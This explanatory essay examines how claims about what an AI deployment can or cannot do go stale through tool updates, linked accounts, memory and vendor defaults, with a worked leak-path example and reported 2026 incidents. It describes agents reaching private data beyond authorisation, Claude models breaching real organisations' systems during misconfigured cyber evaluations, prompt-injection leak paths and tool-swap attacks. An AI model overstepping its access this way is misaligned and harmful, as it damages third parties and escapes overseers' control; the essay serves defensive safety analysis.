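# Configuration drift and how long claims about an AI deployment's permissions stay true

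## What does it mean to say that a deployment permits or prevents something?

Configuration drift is a growing gap between a computer system's recorded configuration and the one it is actually running. System administrators use the term for servers and cloud services. Companies now also run AI models as agents, which act through software tools, connected accounts and stored data. Drift matters for AI safety because some arguments that an agent is safe depend on exactly which tools and accounts it has.

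A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. It can rule out a given harm because the model lacks the skill to cause it, or because the model has the skill but no opportunity to use it. For example, nobody may have connected a payment tool, opened a network route or given it a password. Tests of the model support the first ground, and the model stays the same until somebody retrains or replaces it. The second ground depends on the model's surroundings, which an employee can change in an afternoon without touching the model.

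### The model and what surrounds it

When people say that a model can browse the web, they are describing a model with a browser attached. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between a language model, which produces outputs, an agent, which adds machinery to choose and carry out actions, and a deployed service, which adds infrastructure, permissions and people with responsibilities. Memory, autonomy and access to resources belong to the larger system, so nobody can determine them by examining the model alone.

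What counts as part of a model is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with its core function, which takes in a list of word fragments and scores every candidate for the next one. They treat the hidden instructions, the content filters and any outside program that runs the model's code as background conditions. By contrast, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models, counts versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, so a statement about "the model" in that document can be about its tools.

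The narrower convention is more useful for asking what changes and what stays the same. Under this convention, a deployment is a model running in one setting, with its instructions, tools, data, accounts, users and surrounding infrastructure. Its configuration is the set of settings, tools, credentials, network rules and safeguards that determine what the deployment makes possible.

### Affordances, and three senses of "can"

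The psychologist J. J. Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an environment offers a creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the edibility of an apple and the walkability of a trail as examples. What a thing affords depends on who encounters it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler.

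In November 2023 a group at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried the word over to AI. For Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, the available affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment offers it. Access to the internet is their standard example. They trace affordances to how widely a developer distributes the system, which tools and interfaces it has, whether it trains on live interaction or on a fixed dataset, and which guardrails stand in its way. They then split "what the system can do" into three sets:

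- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot saved in cold storage, with no computer running it, keeps its absolute capability to chat.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that is good at browsing but has no internet connection lacks browsing as a contextual capability.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided. With a web browser it could find a calculator page, which puts the sum within reach.

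Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. A new affordance enlarges the first two sets but not the third, so a system can become able to do more while its model stays the same. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to examine proposed changes in affordances.

The middle set, reachable capabilities, matters most for safety. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange text with researchers through a terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it could persuade the researchers to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities are large. A claim that covers only the system's current tools would be true but would provide little assurance of safety.

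The scheme is less tidy for system prompts and retrieval databases (document stores that a model consults as it answers). Sharkey and colleagues count these as parts of the AI system and hold that changing them changes its absolute capabilities. For example, a manual for hacking software, pasted into the prompt, may teach a system to do something that the bare model could not. Installing a plugin often adds both an interface and instructions for using it. On the narrower convention above, both belong to the configuration, and the model is what remains without them.

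Other writers use these terms differently, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for governing AI agents inside organisations, applies "affordances" to an agent's components and design, including the language model itself, and "capabilities" to the actions the agent can take with its tools, such as executing code. It lists internet and search access as a capability, while for Sharkey and colleagues such access is the standard example of an affordance. The European Commission's text puts access to tools under a heading for "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", along with the number of users and the balance between attackers and defenders, but doesn't specify which entries are affordances. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public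 Administration* (2026), the relevant affordances include those of people, such as whether a citizen can contest an automated decision.

From here on, an affordance is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world that a deployment gives the system. Capability evidence consists of test results relevant to what a model can do when it has the means.

### General and specific ability

Philosophers had made much the same distinction about people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. If she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she keeps the general ability but loses the specific one. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. Showing that either part is missing is then enough to rule out the specific ability,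 and these parts correspond to the two grounds open to a safety case.

A rival view reverses this and defines a general ability as having the specific ability across some range of circumstances. This seems closer to how AI testing works, because testers only see a model perform in some set-up, with some prompt and tools. Harding and Sharadin similarly define a model as able to do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries", meaning whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X.

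Harding and Sharadin are concerned with general abilities, which are not tied to a particular time. "Jian can hit a home run" describes a general ability, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" does not. They also consider a model behind an imaginary filter that catches every instance of some harmful output. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability and lacks only a "deployment-specific" one. The filter masks the ability without removing it, so if the filter fails, the harmful output returns with no further training.

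### The form of an affordance claim

An affordance claim is a statement that a named deployment does or does not make some action possible at a given time. The negative kind, on which a safety case would rest, reads in full:

*In deployment D, at time t, for users U, no available sequence of actions leads to X.*

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant that can search the help pages and read order records, and states that the assistant cannot move money. D is that assistant with those two tools; the same model in the finance department, with a payment tool, is another deployment and needs its own claim. The time t is when the check is made. U might be customers who have logged in, and the claim may be false for staff whose accounts unlock more functions. The wording of X also matters, because "issues a refund" is narrower than "causes money to leave the company", and a system that cannot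 do the first may still do the second by changing the delivery address on an expensive order.

"The system can do X" means that at least one action sequence available to the specified users at the specified time ends in X. "The system cannot do X" means that none does. If a change only adds sequences, a true positive claim stays true because the old sequence is still available, but a negative claim becomes false if even one new sequence ends in X. If a change only removes sequences, a true negative claim stays true, but a positive claim becomes false if no remaining sequence ends in X. Adding a component doesn't always add sequences, since a new safeguard removes them.

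The number of paths also grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with ten tools can make 1,000 different three-call sequences if it may repeat a tool. An eleventh tool brings the total to 1,331. Testing only the new tool by itself misses the 330 new sequences that combine it with old tools.

A claim that a model lacks a skill is fragile too, though for another reason. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, "the model is unable to do X" means that no background conditions would bring X out. Sharkey and colleagues accept that tests of behaviour can show that a capability is present but can never conclusively show that it is absent. Better elicitation (the prompts, tools, attempts and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do) may therefore overturn the claim later. If the model has not changed in the meantime, the claim was false from the start, whereas a negative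 affordance claim can be true when it is made and become false a day later.

The two kinds of claim are not fully independent. The claim that "no available sequence leads to X" has to cover every path the system can reach, including any that depend on a person's actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. If an assistant talks to people who can change its settings, the truth of the claim therefore depends partly on how persuasive the model is. It depends only on the configuration when nobody in contact with the system can open a path to X.

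### What is possible and what somebody has authorised

Stix and colleagues keep the 2023 definition of affordances and add the concept of permissions, which are the actions that a system has authority to take. In their example, an AI system may be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no way to open the site, in which case it can't use the permission.

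"Permission" can refer to what a deployment's configuration makes possible or to what its instructions allow, and an affordance claim has to separate the two. If the system's account is read-only and the site rejects any attempt to post, the configuration leaves no path to posting. If the only barrier is an instruction not to post, the path exists and safety depends on the model obeying it. An instruction may well make X unlikely, but it cannot make the claim "no available sequence leads to X" true.

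*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents cross boundaries of this second sort. In one scenario, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record the agent already has is enough to write it. The agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft, though no attacker has told it to. The study tested 13 language models on 648 tasks that follow this pattern, each with a legitimate route that is sufficient but laborious and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs, while the Llama models, which completed far fewer, stayed below 18%.

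These rates come from a stress test full of temptations, so they do not estimate how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. They may also overstate how avoidable the behaviour was, because people who audited 20 of the tasks judged the legitimate route feasible in only 70% of them. However, in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without crossing a line.

Cao and colleagues call the behaviour "authorization drift", but it is not configuration drift. The tools were the same at the end of each run as at the start, and the agent had access to the manager's mailbox throughout. It was always correct to say that the agent *may not* read the mailbox, but never correct to say that it *cannot*. If an agent used its access to change the settings themselves, for example by granting itself a new credential that the record does not show, it would cause configuration drift.

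### Drift, shelf life and claims that were wrong at birth

Administrators of cloud services often write down the configuration they want in a file, and a program compares the live environment with the file and changes the environment to match. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes how the environment can still differ from the file. During set-up, a bug may leave a virtual machine without its security rules, or apply a permission to only some of the services it should cover, without producing an error message. Later, an automatic update may alter a setting, or an engineer may bypass the file to make an emergency fix by hand.

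Drift in this sense often occurs when an affordance claim becomes false, but either can happen without the other. A changed logging interval is drift, but it doesn't make any new action possible. The retailer might also add a payment tool to its support assistant through the proper process and update the file the same day. There would be no drift, because the file would match the deployment, but last month's statement that the assistant cannot move money would now be false.

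A claim has expired when it was true at its last check but a later change has made it false. Its shelf life is how long after that check people can rely on it. A claim past its shelf life may still be true, but people no longer have reason to believe it without checking again. A claim is wrong at birth when it was already false when someone made it. The permission that silently failed to apply leads to such a claim if the person making it read the file but did not test the live service. A claim that a model lacks a skill was also wrong at birth if it is later overturned and the model has not changed.

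A simple model shows why the difference matters. Suppose that changes which open a path to X arrive at random at an average rate of λ per day, that nobody reverses them, and that the original check had a probability q of missing a path that was already there. The probability that the claim is true s days after the check is then

(1 − q) × e^(−λs).

With a perfect check (q = 0) and one such change every 200 days on average, the probability falls to 95% after about ten days. For anyone who needs 95% confidence, the claim therefore has a shelf life of about ten days, which another check renews. If q is 10%, the probability starts at 90%, so the claim never meets the 95% standard. Repeating the same check every hour would not help, because it would miss the same path each time. These numbers are invented, and real changes come in bursts, but frequent re-checking reduces only the uncertainty from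 new changes (λs), and lowering q requires a different and better check.

An operator who compares today's configuration with a snapshot from the day of the claim will find the emergency fix but not the permission that never applied, because the snapshot already contains that fault. Comparing the live system with the written file would reveal both, provided the file describes a configuration with no path to X.

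## How do new tools, integrations and memory make such a claim false?

Five kinds of change could falsify the retailer's claim that its support assistant cannot move money. The retailer could connect a payment tool, the publisher of a tool the assistant already uses could change that tool, a user could link an account, a memory feature could carry notes from one session to the next, or the company that supplies the model could change the model. The retailer's own records would show the payment tool, but they may not show any of the other four changes.

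### The operator adds a tool or plug-in

Here the operator, the company that runs the deployment, makes the change itself. Many tools now come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI systems find and call tools that other parties run on programs called servers. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol.

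A new tool lets the AI carry out new sequences of actions, using the tool alone or with the old ones. Adding a tool is the easiest of the five changes to notice, because the operator's staff do it and usually record it. The person who made the safety claim may still miss it, for example if they work in another department and the people who administer the tools don't know that a claim depends on the list of tools.

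Some companies place a gateway between their assistants and their tools, so an assistant's tool list shows less of what it can do. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway called SCOUT that gives an assistant two tools. One searches a catalogue of tools, and the other runs what the search finds. When an administrator changes the catalogue, a scheduled update makes the change searchable within 15 minutes. The assistant may then be able to do something new, although its own list still has two entries. Unless the gateway limits what each assistant can find, a claim about what an assistant can do has to cover the whole catalogue.

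An operator may accept a risky tool because they expect a person to confirm each use. The software development kits (SDKs) used to build AI applications leave that confirmation to the developer. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that all 16 SDKs it examined ship with approval switched off, although 12 offer an approval option or a point where the developer can insert a check. It also cites another group's finding that only 37.2% of MCP client applications (the programs that connect an assistant to servers) contain a step that blocks a call until a person agrees. The claim "No refund goes out without a supervisor's consent" would be false from the start in an application whose developer never turned the option on.

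The operator's review may also rely on the publisher's description of a tool. Publishers can label an MCP tool as read-only or destructive, but the protocol's maintainers warn that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment for running software.

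### A publisher changes a tool after its approval

An MCP server describes each tool with a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. Once the user or operator approves the tool, the assistant can call it. The publisher can later change the description, schema or underlying program without changing the tool's name.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected every other input. Version 0.1.35 also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was backward compatible by the usual standard. However, the agent could now choose the shell, and a rule about which commands are safe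 in one shell may not hold in another.

Ameur and colleagues checked several other updates of this kind by hand. In one, a tool from the web-scraping service Firecrawl gained an input for a "webhook" address, to which the service can send data. An update to an existing tool can therefore give an assistant a new destination for data.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require anyone to approve a server's tools again when they change. *Tools* (2026), part of the current MCP specification, allows a server's set of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that a server that supports change notices send one when this happens, and the notice does not describe what changed. MCP's *Subscriptions* (2026) prohibits servers from sending these notices to clients that haven't asked for them.

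Each tool list also includes a freshness hint, which indicates how long a client can reasonably reuse its copy (five minutes in the specification's example). A client that fetches the list again will receive the new definition, but the client's developer decides what it does with that definition. The specification recommends that applications let a person refuse tool calls and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. A user can then stop a particular call but has no particular reason to reread the tool's definition.

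Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and security scanners and found none that asks for new approval when a tool's inputs widen, though they could not determine this for two of them. Microsoft's code editor VS Code, for example, keeps an existing approval if the tool's identifier stays the same. The only check for changed definitions they found is an optional one in an SDK from Vercel. One reason, according to *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), is that clients often attach approval to a tool's name or to a session and don't usually fetch and compare the full definition before each call.

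Where a tool runs partly determines whether the person who made the claim could notice that the tool has changed. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that a publisher can change a remote tool without the user doing anything. A tool on the user's own machine changes only when somebody installs an update. They could review the tool then, though Schneider thinks few people do. The public MCP registry is little help in spotting changes because it doesn't store tool definitions. Kraishan (2026) also found in *Same Name, Different Server* that 4.2% of registered servers with more than one version had moved to a different host under the same name.

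Even a perfect comparison of definitions would miss some changes. Ameur and colleagues staged several attacks, with a script in place of the AI model, to test different rules for when a client should suspend a changed tool. The strictest rule, which suspended a tool after any change to its definition, blocked every attack that relied on such a change. But no rule blocked an attack in which the definition stayed identical and the program behind it behaved differently. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a wallpaper tool whose publisher later makes it search the user's documents as well, under the same name and version number. An operator could not detect this change by rereading the definition.

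### Users connect their own accounts

When a user signs in to a mail, calendar or file service and lets the assistant act through the account, the assistant can now reach whatever the account and the granted permissions allow. The operator's list of integrations may stay the same, because the connector was already on it.

The tools available to an assistant can differ from one user to the next, because Model Context Protocol allows a server to return different tools depending on the credentials sent with the request. An inspector who tries the assistant from a test account has checked the claim for that account only. This is one reason a claim about what the assistant can do has to state which users it covers.

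Inherited permissions are often broader than the task requires. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports on a 2026 survey by Delinea, which sells identity-security software. IT leaders surveyed described using a person's existing permissions as the limit on what that person's agent could reach. Those permissions may include privileges unrelated to the agent's task that the employee has accumulated over years.

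The assistant's access can also exceed the user's own. Schneider notes that MCP does not by itself pass the user's identity from the application to the server. A server with a powerful account may then use that account for anyone who sends a request, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Unless the server's developer has added a check, a junior employee's assistant could retrieve records that the employee isn't allowed to open.

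An assistant can also keep its access after the task ends. When a user connects an account, the assistant typically receives a credential that works until it expires or somebody revokes it. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access at the end of a session. Some organisations revoked access on a schedule or left it in place until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools. Some could cancel a credential immediately but needed more time to end a session already running.

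The average number of open connections equals the rate at which users open them multiplied by how long each one lasts. If a company's employees connect ten accounts a day and each connection closes after an hour, the average number open is about 0.4 (10 × 1/24). If each lasts 90 days, the average is 900. The employees may be doing the same work in both cases, but with the longer-lived credentials the company's claims have to hold for about 900 open connections at once.

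The person who made the claim may have little chance of seeing these connections. In the same survey, 76% of employees said they had at some point bypassed approval to use AI tools on work systems. Only 36% of IT respondents said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. The figures are self-reported and Delinea has a commercial interest in these problems, so they are better evidence that lingering access is common than of how common it is.

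### Memory carries information between sessions

A language model retains information between conversations only if something outside the model stores it and supplies it again. A memory feature does this, for example by saving notes to a file or searching a database of earlier conversations. Once the operator or a user turns the feature on, using the assistant changes what is stored.

Memory refutes any claim that depends on each session starting empty. Some safety rules do depend on this. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

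- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The rule treats a new session as one with a fresh context window, the text available to the model. Suppose that on Monday an assistant with no access to private data reads a stranger's message and saves a summary. On Tuesday it handles no outside messages, but it reads customer records and sends email. Each session complies when counted alone. But if Tuesday's session loads Monday's summary, the context window may contain both the stranger's words and the customer records, in a session that can send email. The count therefore has to cover all sessions that share a store.

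Shared memory can also spread a problem from one session to others. In the simplest case, one session saves a mistaken note that small refunds need no receipt, and later sessions that read the note may act on it.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a more serious possibility, in which a model passes its tests before release but one copy later meets a rare situation the tests didn't include and adopts goals its developers did not intend. If that copy writes text that other copies will read, for example in a shared codebase or a memory file, the goals could spread with no change in the weights (the numbers set by training).

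The post's main example is from when Grok, xAI's model, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The post attributes the spread of this behaviour to text on the internet, so the episode supports the general mechanism but is weak evidence about memory features. Redwood describes spread through vector memory stores, a type of searchable database, as speculative. It also thought consistent hostile behaviour was quite unlikely to arise this way in the models of the time, which included Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because they were poor at long-term planning and stealth. It expects the risk to increase as models improve and developers give them more lasting memory.

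Finally, memory can let a system achieve more without any change to its weights. An assistant might fail at a task on Monday, save a record of what it tried, and succeed on Thursday by starting from its notes. A test with an empty memory would have underestimated the system.

Persistent memory lets a system write notes and reread them later. Redwood lists it among the affordances that developers may grant. The notes can also add ability, as a manual pasted into the prompt can, so a claim that a system cannot do something should specify what its memory contained during the tests.

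The person who made the claim can easily check whether memory is on. The contents of memory are harder to track because they change with use and may be private to each user. The configuration file might read "memory: on" in both January and June, with no configuration drift, but by June the assistant could have six months of notes that nobody has reviewed.

### The model's supplier launches a feature or changes a default

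The company that supplies an assistant can change what the assistant does without any action by the operator, for example by building in a new tool or changing a default setting.

Reports of security faults show roughly when these features came into use. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists products in which researchers had found ways for an attacker to extract a user's data. The list includes ChatGPT's plug-ins (May 2023), Google Bard (November 2023), Slack and Microsoft Copilot (both August 2024), and ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent (February 2025). Each product was in use by the date given, which is not its launch date. According to Willison, the suppliers fixed almost all of these faults promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. A supplier's change can therefore also make a false claim true.

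The number of possible connections has grown since then. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for a new version of MCP was reaching Claude products. Anthropic put downloads of MCP development kits at more than 400 million a month, a fourfold increase that year. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) put the figure for its main kits at close to half a billion. Automated systems may download the same kit many times, so these figures indicate developer activity, not the number of connected assistants. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July and has kept revising it since. Willison calls the product very powerful and extraordinarily confusing.

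A new default can make a claim about permissions false even if the agent's tools stay the same. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for customers on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode the agent can take many actions without asking the user to approve each one, so "a person approves every command" is no longer true for users who keep the default.

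The July 2026 version of MCP made change notices opt-in for each client (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the previous version, a server that supported the notices was supposed to send them without a separate subscription (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2025). An operator whose monitoring relies on the notices could upgrade, fail to subscribe and receive no notice when a tool changes. To the operator, it would look as if no tool had changed.

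Suppliers usually announce new features, but the person who made the claim still has to read the announcement, work out whether it applies to the company's plan and remember which claims it affects. An operator that runs a fixed version of a model inside its own software is less exposed to such changes than one whose staff use the supplier's app.

### A support assistant with no outward channel

The retailer now builds a separate assistant for its support staff. The assistant can read private order records, customer profiles and past complaints. It also reads product reviews and a public help forum, where outsiders can write. It drafts replies, but employees send them by hand from another program. The security team certifies that the assistant cannot send customer data outside the company.

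Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Language models follow instructions in the text they read, and they can't reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from ones that an outsider has planted. An outsider who wants the retailer's customer data therefore needs one component of each kind, and the number of complete leak paths is

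private sources × untrusted sources × outward channels.

For the certified assistant, this product is 3 × 2 × 0 = 0. The logistics team then asks for a tool that looks up parcels on a courier's website. The table lists each addition to the assistant, from its first data source to this request, with a separate review for each.

| Addition | What its reviewer can truthfully write | Complete leak paths afterwards |
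|---|---|---|
| Order records | Read-only, no outward channel | 1 × 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Customer profiles | Read-only, no outward channel | 2 × 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Past complaints | Read-only, no outward channel | 3 × 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Product reviews | Already public, nothing to leak | 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Help forum | Already public, nothing to leak | 3 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Parcel lookup | Opens web pages, has no access to customer records | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 |

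The parcel tool is an outward channel because it accepts any web address, and a request can carry information in the address. The tool itself has no access to customer records, as its reviewer said, but the assistant does and can put what it has read into the request. The certificate is therefore false even though all six reviews are accurate.

The order of the additions doesn't change the result. If the parcel tool had come before the help forum, the count would have been three after the tool and six after the forum.

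The six routes are those by which an outsider's text could trigger a leak, and their number doesn't measure how likely a leak is. The certificate's claim that the assistant *cannot* send customer data out is false even without an outsider, because the assistant could mistakenly send data from any of the three private sources through the parcel tool. If outsiders can write to the web pages that the tool retrieves, those pages are a third untrusted source, and the count rises to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9.

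One tool can fill several of these roles. Willison describes a fault in GitHub's MCP server, which could read public posts that an attacker might have written, read private code and publish changes. Combining tools from different servers may be the more common danger. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers and found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that can send data over a network. Each role appears in only 7% to 11% of servers, but a user who installs several servers can easily end up with all three. For this reason, the protocol's maintainers, in their post on tool labels, treat risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server.

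*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe when combined, if a forbidden outcome requires two components and each agent has only one of them. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The retailer therefore cannot guarantee that the whole system is safe by reviewing each component separately, however carefully. Spera also examined 900 task records from public tests of tool-using AI and found that 42.6% included a step that depended jointly on several earlier ones. Such dependence is therefore common in ordinary work, but the records don't measure how often it leads to harm.

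The parcel tool had a reviewer, but the retailer might not review other changes that would open the same six paths. A publisher could add a destination address to a tool the assistant already had, an employee could connect a personal mail account, or the supplier could switch on web browsing.

Removing one private source afterwards would leave 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 paths. To return to zero, the retailer has to remove every component of one kind. The obvious choice is the parcel tool, because it is the only outward channel. A less drastic option is to let the tool contact only the courier's site, similar to Meta's advice to limit an agent to trusted recipients. An outsider could then no longer choose where the data goes, but the retailer would still have to reword its certificate, because the assistant could send customer data to the courier.

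## What happened when claims about isolation and safeguards were wrong?

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cases in which a limit on what its models could reach, or on who could use them without safeguards, did not work. The causes were ordinary, such as an open network connection and a setting that applied to the wrong people. In the two largest cases the limit had probably never worked, and nobody noticed for months.

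### Test environments with an open internet connection

AI companies measure how well a model can attack computers by giving it capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to retrieve hidden information from a practice network. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these exercises for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Over six runs, three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

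Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and wrote that neither company had known about it. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not start looking until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

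The evidence had therefore been in Anthropic's transcripts for about three months, and finding it took two days. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about the incidents and saw no sign that the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Casar also asked whether anybody had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic had already conceded that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

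The count of three incidents was also too low. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that its July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which extends the known gap to about six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incident of similar or worse severity.

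The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who carried out 10,000 runs in an open environment would have roughly a 65% chance of seeing no breach, so a long record without breaches is weak evidence that an environment is sealed. If only some of the 141,006 runs were really open, the rate per open run would be higher.

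### One layer of defence

A single wrong setting was enough because Anthropic had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, as the company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had deliberately run the models without the classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs) that block cyberattacks in its released products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That was reasonable if the environment was sealed, so the false claim about isolation had helped to justify removing a safeguard that might have made up for the error. Anthropic later tested the classifiers from one of its released models and found that they would have blocked the three incidents in its July report.

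Monitoring was also thin, since Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of a later Anthropic document, places the incidents in a class of traffic of which the company's automated monitor checked 0.2%.

Anthropic had been improving its security since early April, including by setting its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. Even if staff closed Anthropic's own network perfectly, that could have left Irregular's network unchanged.

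With the environment open and the classifiers off, the only remaining safeguard was the model's own conduct. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because Claude had been told that nothing it met was real. In September, it partly withdrew this assessment, saying that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed parts of one incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement in the prompt therefore probably contributed to the model's behavior but doesn't fully explain it.

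In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. The rate was roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is still far too high for the models' behaviour to replace a closed network as a safeguard.

The false statement could also weaken monitoring, since a monitor that relies on the same false premise as the model is not an independent check on it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

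Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them under new rules, including a requirement that testers verify the isolation before each evaluation. It also built a classifier that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model unexpectedly gets internet access. In prompts, testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence was an affordance claim, and it was false when the network turned out to be open. The new one limits what the model is permitted to do, so it still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network. The instruction can't close the connection, but it may help. When Anthropic replayed another of the incidents with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often.

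All four incidents arose in exercises from the same supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* connects them to its earlier reporting of breaches at three AI laboratories that shared one vendor. If the connection is right, several companies' claims about isolation failed together, and each company's belief that its tests were isolated added little evidence that any of them were.

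### Classifiers that did not run

Anthropic also uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The company said it exempted some users from this screening, but manually checked that their organisations were legitimate, that they complied with its policies and that their information security was adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, again listed manual vetting of exempt users among its safeguards. It rated the risk that individuals or small groups would use its models to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

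In August the company's second Risk Report disclosed a far larger group of exempt users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that none of the classifiers screened the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic deployed its first models with these classifiers, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks were too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

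The cause was a flag, a setting attached to traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught. No warnings from these platforms reached a reviewer, so the logs would have looked the same as if 50,000 people had asked nothing dangerous.

Anthropic's evidence for the classifiers would not have revealed the problem either. The February report cites bug bounties, which reward outsiders for getting harmful answers past the classifiers, and other attempts by testers to defeat them. These tests only measure how strong a classifier is where it runs, so they can't detect places where it doesn't run. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) drew a similar lesson, that if somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had avoided them entirely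 rather than defeated them.

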